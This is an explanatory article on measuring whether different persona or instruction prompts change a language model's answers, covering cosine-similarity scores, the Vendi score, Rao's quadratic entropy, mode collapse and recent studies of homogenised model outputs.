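# Measuring whether different prompts make a language model give different answers

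## What is compared when one question is asked under many prompts

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to other text, called a prompt. A prompt often combines a question with instructions for answering it, such as to play a retired nurse, put fairness above efficiency, or write in short sentences. Cross-prompt similarity measures how much these instructions affect the answers. A researcher keeps the question fixed, changes the instructions, and calculates how alike the answers are. If the model gives much the same answer when told to play a farmer, a nurse, or a shopkeeper, the instructions may be having little effect.

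People vary the prompt largely to get varied answers, for example when they ask a model to stand in for a thousand survey respondents, so they don't want the answers to be very similar. Many researchers take high similarity as a sign that training has narrowed what the model will produce. Others respond that answers to one question will always resemble each other, or that only human answers to the same question can show how much variety to expect. Judging between these views requires knowing which answers are being compared.

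### The set-up

The *input* is the question or task, and the *conditioning prompt* is the persona, value, role or style instruction around it. The researcher combines one input with each of K conditioning prompts and draws n answers under each, for K × n answers in all. The researcher needs more than one answer per prompt because a model normally picks each next word partly at random, so the same prompt gives different text on different runs.

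In one experiment, *What's the Difference?* (2025) tested three opinion questions under a "conservative" and an "open" persona, drawing 500 outputs for every combination. It analyzed each question separately so that differences in topic would not be mistaken for differences in persona. Word pairs such as "traditional" and "roles", or "order" and "stability", appeared more often under the conservative persona. While this experiment compared word patterns, cross-prompt similarity compares whole answers, using embeddings to compute one number for each pair.

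### Turning answers into numbers

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a text. A separate program, the embedding model, produces the list and is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar content. The lists are long; *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), a comparison of language models on marketing tasks, used 1,024 numbers for each answer.

One can picture each list as an arrow from a common starting point. *Cosine similarity* is the cosine of the angle between two arrows u and v:

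$$s(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products. The denominator is the product of the arrows' lengths, so the result depends only on their directions. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) give (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, and doubling every number in either list leaves this unchanged. The lists (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at a right angle and give 0, and two arrows in the same direction give 1.

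*Semantic Variability of Replies Across LLMs* (2026) describes embedding similarity as a widely used way of comparing what texts mean. In practice, similarity values cluster in a part of the range that depends on the embedding model, so a score of 0.8 from one embedding model may not indicate the same closeness in meaning as 0.8 from another.

### Cross-prompt and same-prompt similarity

Write $v_{k,i}$ for the embedding of the i-th answer under conditioning prompt k. *Cross-prompt similarity*, or B (for "between"), is the mean similarity of answers to the same input under different conditioning prompts:

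$$B = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{k<l} \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} s(v_{k,i}, v_{l,j})$$

*Same-prompt similarity*, or W (for "within"), is the mean similarity of repeated answers under one conditioning prompt, averaged over the prompts:

$$W = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k} \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} s(v_{k,i}, v_{k,j})$$

The *coverability score* is 1 − B. A higher score means the prompts produced answers that were further apart. There are other ways to combine the pairs, but a plain mean is the easiest to follow.

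In an invented example, a model answers the question "What should the town do with the empty lot beside the school?" twice as a farmer, twice as a nurse and twice as a shopkeeper. The farmer wants a vegetable garden, the nurse wants a garden with benches for convalescents, and the shopkeeper wants a weekly market. The six answers make 15 pairs, of which three are within a persona and twelve are across personas, four for each combination of two personas. Each cell of the table gives the mean similarity of its pairs.

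| | Farmer | Nurse | Shopkeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Farmer** | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| **Nurse** | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| **Shopkeeper** | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

The diagonal compares each persona's two answers, so W is (0.88 + 0.84 + 0.86) / 3 = 0.86. The three distinct cells off the diagonal give B = (0.80 + 0.74 + 0.77) / 3 = 0.77. The coverability score is 0.23. The two gardens are closest together and the market is furthest from the vegetable plot, roughly as a reader of the answers would expect.

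Suppose a second model has the same B of 0.77, and the same coverability score of 0.23, but a W of only 0.78. For this model, switching from the farmer to the nurse changes the answer hardly more than asking the farmer again. B alone cannot distinguish the two models, so the set-up also includes W.

*Ask, Answer, and Detect* (2025) compares a language model's answers to a 60-item questionnaire, filled in while playing particular users, by measuring the distance between sets of answers. Two attempts at the same user were 0.282 apart on average. Two different users with the same personality type were 0.529 apart, nearly twice as far, so the answers depended on something about the individual user beyond the noise of repeated runs.

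"Coverability score" is a working label, and no published paper appears to define "coverability" in this sense. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) used the same calculation, one minus average cosine similarity, as a diversity score, but did not vary personas. "Coverability" already has another meaning in the theory of reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error. *Scalable Online Exploration via Coverability* (Amortila, Foster and Krishnamurthy, 2024) describes it as a measure of how well the best single distribution of data can cover the situations that any strategy under consideration would reach. A low value is desirable there because exploring then takes fewer trials. The score also differs from *coverage*, the share of a reference set, usually human answers, that has at least one model answer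 close by. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) reports this kind of quantity.

### Four kinds of sameness

"The model always says the same thing" can describe at least four different observations, and people often quote evidence for one to support another.

| Observation | What stays fixed | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition under one prompt | Model, input, conditioning prompt | Only the random draw |
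| Sameness across prompts | Model, input | Conditioning prompt |
| Sameness across models | Input and prompt | Model |
| Sameness across questions | Model | Input |

The best-documented of these is repetition under one prompt. Kirk and colleagues drew 16 answers to each of 500 inputs from models trained only to imitate example answers and from models further trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a second model learns which answers people prefer, and its scores guide the training. The RLHF models gave much less varied answers to the same input. In newer models, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) tracked an embedding-based diversity score through the stages of post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The score for repeated answers to one input fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in one line of descendants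 and 0.11 in another. These results concern W, which can be high while B is low if a model repeats itself closely under each persona but answers differently from one persona to another.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) argues, in part, that different models give similar answers to the same open-ended question. Across 100 such questions, the average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and in some cases two models wrote an identical motto for a social media page. The study used no personas, so it doesn't show whether a persona would have changed any of those models' answers.

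To measure sameness across questions, a researcher compares answers to different inputs. When Kirk and colleagues pooled one answer per input, RLHF still reduced diversity, but by less than among answers to the same input and only on some of their metrics. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) compared the manner of replies instead of their wording. Three leading models responded to 1,280 personal situations from Reddit, and a judge model put 91.3 to 99.8 percent of their replies into one supportive, reassuring category, against 46.2 percent of the human replies. Such advice can keep the same stance across situations even when its content differs completely.

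Inconsistent terms add to the confusion. Kumar and colleagues use "persona collapse" for this single reassuring stance. *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same phrase for sameness across prompts, where many assigned personas end up giving similar responses. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, calls the field's terminology fragmented, with separate literatures using "homogenization", "mode collapse" and "erasure" for related forms of low variation.

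### Mode collapse and ignored prompts

The term "mode collapse" comes from image generation. A generative adversarial network consists of a generator, which turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator, which tries to tell those images from real ones. A mode is a peak in a distribution, a type of output that occurs often. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) explains that the name refers to a generator that should learn a distribution with many peaks but produces samples from only a few, so that different random inputs lead to the same output. Ian Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) notes that complete collapse is rare but partial collapse is common. In partial collapse, the generator produces many images with the same colours or textures, or several views of the same dog.

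The term then moved to language models. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) applies it to the loss of variety after fine-tuning by reinforcement learning. In this wider use, mode collapse means that a generator puts most of its probability on a few of the outputs it should be able to produce. The mathematics of preference training shows how that can happen without anyone intending it. Training of this kind typically maximises a reward r while penalising departures from the base model, and the ideal solution gives an answer y to a prompt x the probability

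$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where a larger β means a weaker penalty. Take two answers that the base model finds equally likely, with rewards that differ by 0.1. At β = 10 the better-rewarded answer becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other. At β = 50 it becomes about 148 times as likely. A slight preference among the people who rated the answers can thus turn into near-certainty in the model.

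*Homogenisation* is a looser term, meaning that outputs are more alike than those of a comparison group, such as human writers or an earlier model. The word has no definite meaning unless that group is stated, as Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) stress in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Low variation is not always a fault. Dhingra observes that a factual question calls for the same answer every time and a request for story ideas does not, while a request for medical advice can call for both settled facts and a range of treatments.

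A model can also fail by ignoring its conditioning prompt, even if its answers vary. For example, it might have twenty uses for the empty lot and pick among them at random, whichever persona it is given. Both W and B would be low, so the model would not have collapsed in the ordinary sense, but the personas would have no effect. Hong and Košecká (2026), in *Conditional Collapse in Sign Language Production*, found a similar failure in systems that turn sentences into signing movements. Two of their systems produced movements that varied more from sentence to sentence than real signing does, yet each movement was barely closer to the correct signing for its sentence than to the signing for a random one. A language model with the same failure could still get a high coverability score.

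Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, distinguish *default collapse*, where a model without special instructions keeps to one perspective, from a loss of *steerability*, a prompt's ability to move the model away from its default. Neither implies the other. An assistant may suggest recipes with meat by default and switch at once for a vegan, and there is little wrong with that. But in the paper's experiments the two developed together. When the researchers trained models toward one side of a cultural-value disagreement, such as individualism against collectivism, that side came to dominate ordinary answers, and instructions to take the opposite side gradually stopped working. Where steering failed on multiple-choice questions, the models gave the same answer, the trained side's, whichever side the prompt asked for.

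### Who needs the measure

Whether different prompts change a model's answers matters most directly to people who build simulated survey populations. Xiao and colleagues wrote 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each, from age and country to political leaning and hobbies. In one of their examples, two very different personas gave the same neutral rating on a sensitive moral question, and the most conservative and most liberal groups of personas also clustered on that rating. A simulated poll with this problem doesn't represent a thousand distinct respondents, even if it uses a thousand personas. A simple check is to ask the same question without the persona, and *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) includes this control in its comparison with real survey data.

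*Verbalized Sampling* traces part of mode collapse to raters' systematic preference for familiar text, which leads preference data (records of which answers people liked better) to push models toward typical replies. Model outputs are also used to train other models, and *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) warns that uniform outputs can carry bias and degradation into the next generation. Developers often add personas when generating such training data to get more variety. *Measuring Lexical Diversity of Synthetic Data Generated through Fine-Grained Persona Prompting* (2025) examines whether this works for vocabulary, and B can be used to examine whether it works for content.

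Researchers on *pluralistic alignment* want AI systems to serve people who disagree about values. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways in which a model can do so:

- An *Overton pluralistic* model presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question.
- A *steerably pluralistic* model faithfully takes up a particular perspective on request.
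- A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

Cross-prompt similarity means something different for each kind of pluralism. A model that gives every persona the same balanced overview of a controversy has a very high B. This may be excellent Overton pluralism, but it is useless to someone who asked for one side's case. For steerable pluralism, a B close to W is a bad sign wherever the requested perspectives should lead to different answers, though a low B does not show that each answer fits its perspective. For distributional pluralism, the right value of B depends on the population. If nine in ten people would keep the empty lot as a garden, a faithful set of personas should mostly say so too, and B should be high.

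## How the scores are calculated

A score such as B depends on a *similarity function*, which gives each pair of answers a number, and an *aggregation*, which combines those numbers into one. Cosine similarity with a plain mean is only one possible combination. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) collected 21 diversity measures that start from embeddings. They found that researchers had published the same calculation under several names, and had also used one name for different calculations. For instance, "remote-clique" is a sum of distances in one paper and a mean in another.

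### Comparing two answers

The simplest similarity functions count shared words. The *Jaccard similarity* of two texts is the number of distinct words they share, divided by the total number of distinct words across both. Suppose three replies about the town's empty lot are "Turn the lot into a garden", "Turn the lot into a market" and "Grow vegetables there". The first two replies share five of seven distinct words and score 0.71. The first and third share no words and score 0, although they make nearly the same proposal.

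*Texygen* (Zhu, Lu et al., 2018) introduced *Self-BLEU* to detect mode collapse in text generators. It builds on BLEU, which measures how many of a text's short word sequences also occur in reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each answer using all the other answers as references, then averages the results, so a high score means a repetitive set. The score depends heavily on the length of the sequences. One model in *Texygen* scored 0.916 with the two-word version and 0.408 with the five-word version. The score also tends to rise with the number of answers, because a phrase counts as a match if any other answer contains it. Like Jaccard similarity, Self-BLEU does not count paraphrases as matches.

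Embedding cosine can score "Grow vegetables there" as similar to the garden answer. The differences it ignores depend on the embedding model. When Su and colleagues switched to an embedding model trained on writing style, their diversity measures no longer picked up differences in meaning. Even a good embedding model gives only one number per pair of answers, which mixes topic, stance, tone and format. A researcher who knows which differences matter can specify them instead. *Improving Structural Diversity of Blackbox LLMs via Chain-of-Specification Prompting* (Young, Gardner and colleagues, 2024) describes poems by 300 yes-or-no features, such as kinds of rhyme and meter, and measures how many combinations of features a set of poems contains. On word-sequence and embedding measures, human writing sometimes scored as less varied than the models' writing. Young and colleagues take this as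 evidence that those measures capture a different kind of diversity.

Another approach is to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) counts two answers as equivalent if each implies the other. A classifier reads the question with both answers and labels the relation as entailment, neutral or contradiction, then does the same with the answers in reverse order. Both labels must be entailment. The classifier needs the question because "Paris" alone implies nothing about France's capital. The algorithm then sorts the answers into groups, comparing each new answer with one member of every existing group and starting a new group if none matches.

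In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. They summarise the spread by *entropy*, −Σ p ln p for probabilities p, which is zero when one outcome has all the probability and ln n when n outcomes are equally likely. The entropy is 0.94 over the three wordings and 0.33 over the two meanings. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an *effective number*, the number of equally likely outcomes that would have the same entropy. Here it is 2.6 for wordings but only 1.4 for meanings.

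Two-way entailment ignores degrees of difference. It counts a vegetable garden and a garden with benches as different, just as it does a garden and a market. It also suits short factual answers better than paragraphs, because if one answer adds a single detail, the other no longer entails it. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes kernel language entropy, which keeps graded entailment scores and can therefore capture that answers are related but not equivalent.

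A language model can also act as the judge. *VISTA* (2026) instructs one to assess whether the core claim of one response covers the core claim of the other, ignoring wording and level of detail. Extra detail then distorts the score less, but the score depends on what the judge model identifies as the core claim. Schaeffer and colleagues object that judge models give higher ratings to text resembling their own output, and that the ratings shift with the phrasing of the instructions. The choice of judge can also change the result. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) calculated entropy over groups of equivalent answers, once using a large language model to determine equivalence and once using BERT, an older and smaller model. The two results had a correlation of 0.93 on paraphrases generated with little randomness and 0.72 on paraphrases generated with more. Only a comparison with human ratings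 can show which function comes closest to human judgement.

### What the mean depends on

For embeddings of length 1, the mean cosine similarity has a simple geometric form. Let $v_1, \dots, v_n$ be the embeddings and $\bar v$ their average. The squared length of the average is

$$\|\bar v\|^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} v_i \cdot v_j$$

The double sum has n² terms. In n of them an answer meets itself and contributes 1. The other n(n − 1) terms are the similarities between different answers, with mean $\bar s$. The sum is therefore n + n(n − 1)$\bar s$, and solving for $\bar s$ gives

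$$\bar s = \frac{n\|\bar v\|^2 - 1}{n-1}$$

If the vectors all point the same way, their average also has length 1 and the mean similarity is 1. The more they diverge, the more they cancel out and the shorter their average becomes. The identity also makes it possible to calculate the mean similarity of a thousand answers from one average vector instead of comparing all 499,500 pairs.

*Rao's quadratic entropy*, a diversity measure that ecologists use, is the mean dissimilarity over all n² pairings, including each item with itself. With 1 minus cosine as the dissimilarity,

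$$Q = 1 - \|\bar v\|^2, \qquad \bar s = 1 - \frac{n}{n-1}\,Q$$

Q also equals the total variance, which is the average squared distance between each answer's vector and the average vector. Schaeffer and colleagues convert between Q and mean similarity. With 50 answers per model, their Q of 0.191 corresponds to a mean similarity of 0.805.

Two scores that look independent can measure the same quantity. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) measured how varied a model's answers were when it spoke as a member of a demographic group. Its measures included mean pairwise cosine distance and the trace of the covariance matrix, which is the total variance. For embeddings of length 1, these differ only by the factor n/(n − 1), where n is the number of answers, so agreement between them would add no evidence.

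In *Characterising LLM-Generated Competency Questions*, Alharbi, Tamma and colleagues (2026) combined mean pairwise similarity, average distance from the centre, and entropy over five clusters. The first two are closely related, while the entropy adds some information. It measures how evenly the questions fill the five clusters, but it can't show how many topics there are because the researchers set the number of clusters themselves.

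### Counting distinct answers

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that uses the whole pattern of similarities. Put the similarities in an n × n table M, with 1s on the diagonal, and divide every entry by n. The eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ of M/n are numbers that add up to 1. With cosine similarity, each eigenvalue is the share of the answers' total squared length that lies along one of a set of perpendicular directions. The *Vendi score* is the effective number of these directions:

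$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

The Vendi Score of n answers is 1 when all the answers are identical and n when every pair has similarity 0. Friedman and Dieng applied it to sets of five image captions, using word-sequence overlap as the similarity. Captions that five people wrote for the same image scored 4.88 on average. A captioning model that searched for the most probable wordings produced the equivalent of three distinct captions out of five.

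This adds information that the mean leaves out. For example, ten answers might form two groups of five, with similarity 0.95 between answers in the same group and 0.60 between answers in different groups. There are 20 pairs within the groups and 25 across them, so the mean is (20 × 0.95 + 25 × 0.60) / 45 = 0.756. Ten answers in which every pair has similarity 0.756 would have the same mean, even though they don't form two groups.

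For the two groups, the eigenvalue for what all ten answers share is (1 + 4 × 0.95 + 5 × 0.60) / 10 = 0.78. The eigenvalue for the contrast between the groups is (1 + 4 × 0.95 − 5 × 0.60) / 10 = 0.18. The other eight eigenvalues, for differences within the groups, are each (1 − 0.95) / 10 = 0.005. In the evenly spaced set, the eigenvalue for the shared part is again 0.78, and the other nine are each (1 − 0.756) / 10 = 0.0244. The entropies are 0.714 for the two groups and 1.010 for the evenly spaced set, which give Vendi scores of 2.04 and 2.75.

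| | Two groups of five | Ten evenly spaced answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean similarity | 0.756 | 0.756 |
| Rao's Q | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Eigenvalues | 0.78, 0.18, eight of 0.005 | 0.78, nine of 0.0244 |
| Vendi score | 2.04 | 2.75 |
| Effective rank after centring | 2.34 | 9 |
| Clusters, joining pairs above 0.80 | 2 | 10 |
| Clusters, joining pairs above 0.75 | 2 | 1 |

Both sets have a mean similarity of 0.756 because the mean depends only on the squared length of the average vector, which is 0.78 in both. The sets differ in how the remaining 0.22 is divided among the other directions, which doesn't affect the mean. In one set, five answers might recommend a garden and five a market, while in the other every pair of answers is equally similar.

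Friedman and Dieng found a molecule-generating program that ranked among the most diverse by average dissimilarity but last by the Vendi score. The rankings differed because the program's output contained clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules, and the clusters were very different from one another.

The set with two groups would have a Vendi score of 1.65 if the answers inside each group were identical. Small differences inside the groups raise it to 2.04, so the score is not a count of the groups. The evenly spaced set can have three or more ideas even though it scores 2.75, because what its answers have in common accounts for 0.78 of the eigenvalue total and lowers the score. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) generalises the measure to a family whose members differ in how much weight they give small eigenvalues. The member of order 2, which is 1/Σλ², gives 1.56 for the set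 with two groups and 1.63 for the evenly spaced set, so most of the difference between them disappears.

*Effective rank* applies the same formula to the eigenvalues of a matrix after rescaling them to add up to 1. For the table M, it equals the Vendi score. Schaeffer and colleagues first centre the embeddings by subtracting the average vector from each one, which removes what the answers share. In the example, this leaves the two groups with one eigenvalue of 0.18 and eight of 0.005, which give an effective rank of 2.34. The evenly spaced set is left with nine equal eigenvalues, which give an effective rank of 9.

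Centring makes the structure much easier to see, but the result no longer depends on how large the differences are. Schaeffer and colleagues asked models for metaphors about twelve topics. The answers about "time" were the most similar by mean cosine but had the second-highest effective rank within models. Most of them compared time to a river, and the small differences between them pointed in many directions.

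Counting clusters gives the most readable result but depends most on the choice of threshold. In the table, lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.75 turns ten clusters into one. The count also depends on how answers are grouped. *VISTA* links every pair of equivalent answers and treats each connected set as a cluster, so if A matches B and B matches C, all three go together even if A and C do not match. A plain count also gives a one-off answer the same weight as a common one. The effective number of clusters corrects this by using each cluster's share of the answers, but different distributions can give similar values. Of the 617 replies in which models gave a single metaphor for time, 85 percent used the river, and the effective number was 1.86, close to the 2 that two equally common metaphors would give.

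Su and colleagues tested how well such measures track diversity. They built datasets of 10,000 items, varied only the number of categories, the evenness of their sizes or the distance between them, and checked whether each measure ranked the datasets correctly. On Wikipedia sentences, a network-based measure called graph entropy did best, with an average rank correlation of 0.88 with the true order, and the Vendi score had 0.77. Mean pairwise distance, the most widely used measure, did well on simulated data, but its correlation was about half as high on the sentences, and they advise against using it. However, their sentences came from many topics, while cross-prompt similarity compares answers to one question. Mean pairwise distance also did better with another embedding model.

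### Within groups, between groups and pooled

Ecologists distinguish diversity within each site (α), diversity between sites (β), and the pooled diversity of all sites (γ). Schaeffer and colleagues illustrate the need for this distinction with two forests that have the same 50 species. In one forest, every plot contains all 50 species, while in the other, each plot contains a single species that differs from plot to plot. The forests have equal pooled diversity, but only the first has diversity within its plots.

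When the groups are of equal size, Rao's quadratic entropy splits exactly:

$$Q_\gamma = Q_\alpha + Q_\beta$$

Here $Q_\alpha$ is the average Q within a group, and $Q_\beta$ is the average squared distance from each group's average vector to the overall average. In the two-group example, 0.22 = 0.04 + 0.18. In the metaphor experiment, each model was a group. Q was 0.191 within models and 0.341 pooled, so differences between models account for 0.150. Effective rank can't be split exactly in this way.

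If each of K conditioning prompts supplies one group, the same algebra gives the coverability score:

$$1 - B = Q_\alpha + \frac{K}{K-1}\,Q_\beta$$

If two prompts had produced the two groups above, the coverability score would be 0.04 + 2 × 0.18 = 0.40, which equals 1 minus the cross-group similarity of 0.60. Scattered answers under each prompt therefore raise the score, just as differences between prompts do.

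### Assumptions behind a mean pairwise score

A mean over pairs is meaningful only under conditions that the formula leaves unstated.

- Similarity is symmetric. This holds for cosine and Jaccard similarity but not for BLEU or one-way entailment: "a vegetable garden" implies "a garden", but the reverse is false. Averaging the two directions restores symmetry and loses the information that one answer contains the other.
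- Every prompt deserves equal weight. If 40 of 50 personas are slight variations on a retired nurse, 780 of the 1,225 pairs of personas compare one nurse with another, and B will probably be high however the model treats the other ten. A simulated population may also need some personas to count more than others. Rao's Q and the Vendi score both have weighted versions.
- One scale fits all questions. Averaging B over many questions assumes that 0.8 indicates the same closeness for each of them. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated how similar answers are when they express different ideas, and the value for a single question ranged from 0.26 to 0.90.
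- Answers have comparable lengths. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) found that longer texts tend to look less diverse. On a score for shared word sequences, news articles averaging 452 words came out at 0.118 and human summaries averaging 52 words at 0.074, where higher means more alike. Conditioning prompts often change length, sometimes by explicit instruction, so part of a difference in B can come from length alone. Cutting every answer to the length of the shortest controls for this crudely, at the price of discarding text.

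## The view that high similarity shows collapse

Many researchers treat high similarity as evidence that a language model has lost much of its range. Jiang and colleagues make the best-known case for this. They describe single models that keep repeating themselves and separate models that independently arrive at the same ideas, and they call the combination an "Artificial Hivemind". The reasoning has four steps:

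1. One or more models answer the same question many times, with settings that let the answers vary.
2. The question has many good answers.
3. The answers come out alike anyway.
4. Without collapse they would have been less alike, so the distribution behind them has narrowed.

Conditioning prompts seem to make the argument stronger. A farmer and a shopkeeper have reasons to disagree about the empty lot, so if a model gives both the same proposal, the question alone doesn't explain the similarity. Jiang and colleagues used ordinary questions without personas, controlled the settings, asked people how open the questions were, and measured how similar the answers were. They assumed that answers without collapse would have been less alike, and the evidence for that has to come from other studies.

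### Similarity within and between models

Jiang and colleagues took their questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They started with 37,426 short English queries and used GPT-4o to separate those with a single right answer from those that allow many. The 26,070 open-ended queries make up the dataset Infinity-Chat. Some ask for a joke about electric vehicles, a tip for managing coworkers or a two-sentence birthday message.

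In the main experiment, more than 70 models answered 100 of these queries 50 times each. The temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely words, was 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Another sampling setting limited each choice to the most likely words that together make up 90 percent of the probability. The researchers used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small to turn the answers into embeddings, then calculated W, the same-prompt similarity, for each model and query.

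For the 25 models in the main analysis, W was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases and above 0.9 in 44 percent. Across all the models, including many small ones, the share above 0.8 was 70 percent. W was above 0.8 on 92 of the 100 queries for Qwen-Max, a large commercial model, but on only 20 for a Qwen2 model with half a billion parameters. The small model's variety may come partly from worse answers, but Jiang and colleagues did not study quality.

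Cutting off the least likely words reduces variety, so the researchers also tried *min-p* sampling at a temperature of 2.0. This method adjusts the cut-off to the model's confidence. Fewer average similarities exceeded 0.9, but 61 percent still exceeded 0.8, so choosing words more randomly did not remove the similarity.

Changing the model sometimes made little difference too. DeepSeek-V3's answers had an average similarity of 0.86 to one another and 0.81 to those of GPT-4o, a model from a different company. The drop was larger for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 0.89 to 0.75. For each query, Jiang and colleagues also picked out the 50 most similar answers from the 25 models. All 50 could have come from one model, but on average they came from about eight.

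Jiang and colleagues' main example is a request for a metaphor about time. When they plotted the answers of 25 models in two dimensions, they saw a large cluster around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". The revised version of October 2026 keeps this description and the conclusion that developers need to address the problem in training, although Schaeffer and colleagues had disputed both in September. Its main text also still gives the prompt as "Write a metaphor about time", but the data came from "Write a metaphor involving time". Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the contrast between river and weaver may oversimplify, and that embeddings may miss some creative variation.

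### Rewording the question

An appendix to the same paper varies the prompt, so it comes closer to measuring cross-prompt similarity. GPT-4.1 wrote four paraphrases of each of 30 queries, and a model acting as judge checked that the meaning had stayed the same. 42 models gave 20 answers to every version. Answers to the original wording had an average similarity of 0.821 to one another and 0.781 to answers to the paraphrases.

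These two numbers resemble W and B, but they don't show that models ignore conditioning prompts. A paraphrase is the same request in different words, so a good model should answer it in much the same way. The test shows that the repetition doesn't depend on one phrasing. In one of the paper's examples, the answers compared time to a river however the request was worded.

The difference of 0.04 is still a useful reference point. If a set of personas produced the same gap between W and B on these queries, the personas would be changing the answers no more than rewording does. The gap was 0.09 in the invented example of the empty lot, but a real comparison would need the same embedding model and questions.

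### Whether the questions leave room to differ

High similarity would be weak evidence of collapse if the questions had only a few reasonable answers. To check whether they did, Jiang and colleagues recruited 86 people to rate 100 queries, with three people rating each query. For 89 of the queries, a majority of raters judged the query open-ended. When asked how many different reasonable answers a query could have, raters chose "more than 20" in 35 percent of cases and "fewer than 3" in 19 percent.

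The raters' counts support the claim that the questions leave room for different answers. They don't measure how much lower the similarity should be, because cosine similarity depends on how close the answers are rather than how many are possible. For example, one Infinity-Chat query is a request for two or three sentences on the potential uses of biofuels. There are many ways to answer it, but all of them will discuss fuel, and most will mention transport or electricity.

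If models used the freedom that open questions allow, their answers should vary more when a question is more open. The average similarity was 0.800 for queries that at least one rater thought had more than 20 answers, and 0.837 for the rest. Jiang and colleagues take the small difference as a sign that models do not necessarily use the extra freedom. However, the raters often disagreed, and a single vote was enough to put a query in the more open group, so this rough division could hide a larger effect.

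### Counting single words

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) avoids embeddings by giving models prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only" and counting identical words as the same answer. With this method, no one has to decide whether a similarity score of 0.8 is high, and a shared topic or writing style cannot make different answers match. The third version, from October 2026, covers 105 models and 96 prompts, with eight attempts at each prompt.

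"Oak" made up 95 percent of the answers about trees, and "hammer" 95 percent of those about tools. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer accounted for at least 80 percent of the total. Other categories were much more varied. For example, honesty was the most common answer about virtues, with only 23 percent. When the prompt was simply to pick a word, 46 percent of the answers were "serendipity".

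Two checks make it less likely that the one-word instruction or word frequency alone explains the repeated answers. Without the instruction to use one word, "oak" still came first in 95 percent of the replies about trees. If models had chosen among the observed answers in proportion to how often the words occur in ordinary text, the top answer would have averaged 12 percent of the total, but it averaged 63 percent.

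Models also tended to agree when they avoided the favourite. Of the condiment answers other than "ketchup", 91 percent were "mustard". Asking for an unusual answer had an effect, but it mostly led to another small set of answers. When Parikh asked an earlier panel of 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44 percent of the answers were "durian" and 34 percent were "rambutan". The panel named 12 different fruits, up from four for the plain request, but the top three made up 84 percent of the answers.

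The models differed in how conventional their answers were. Parikh scored each answer by its *surprisal*, −log₂ p, where p is roughly the answer's share among the other models' answers. A share of one half gives 1 bit, and a share of one quarter gives 2 bits. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest average, 1.00 bits, and Phi-4 had the highest, 5.30. Phi-4's average fell by about 2 bits when Parikh set the temperature to 0, so part of its variety came from random sampling rather than unusual first choices.

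The census measures only the choice of a word. "Name a tree" may also be a request for a typical example, in which case "oak" is a sensible reply. The result is more informative alongside people's answers to similar questions.

### What the answers might have looked like without collapse

Jiang and colleagues compared their scores with the similarity of answers paired at random from the whole collection. All of those pairs scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but most were answers to different questions, so their scores are weak evidence of how similar varied answers to one question would be. Showing that the distribution has narrowed requires a closer comparison, such as with people's answers, the texts the model learned from, or a version of the model with less training.

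Parikh used surveys in which people listed examples of a category, and took each person's first answer. In the 20 categories that the surveys shared with the census, the most common answer made up an average of 36 percent of human responses and 69 percent of the models' responses. For example, "oak" made up 31 percent of people's first answers in its category. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories. One exception was countries, where two thirds of the American participants named the United States.

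Pooling eight answers from each model could distort this comparison, since each person contributed only one, so Parikh also gave each model a single vote in the 14 categories with full human data. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the people. The human participants were American undergraduates from around 2004, and a broader population would probably have varied more. The tasks also differed, because the people listed as many examples as they could while the models gave just one.

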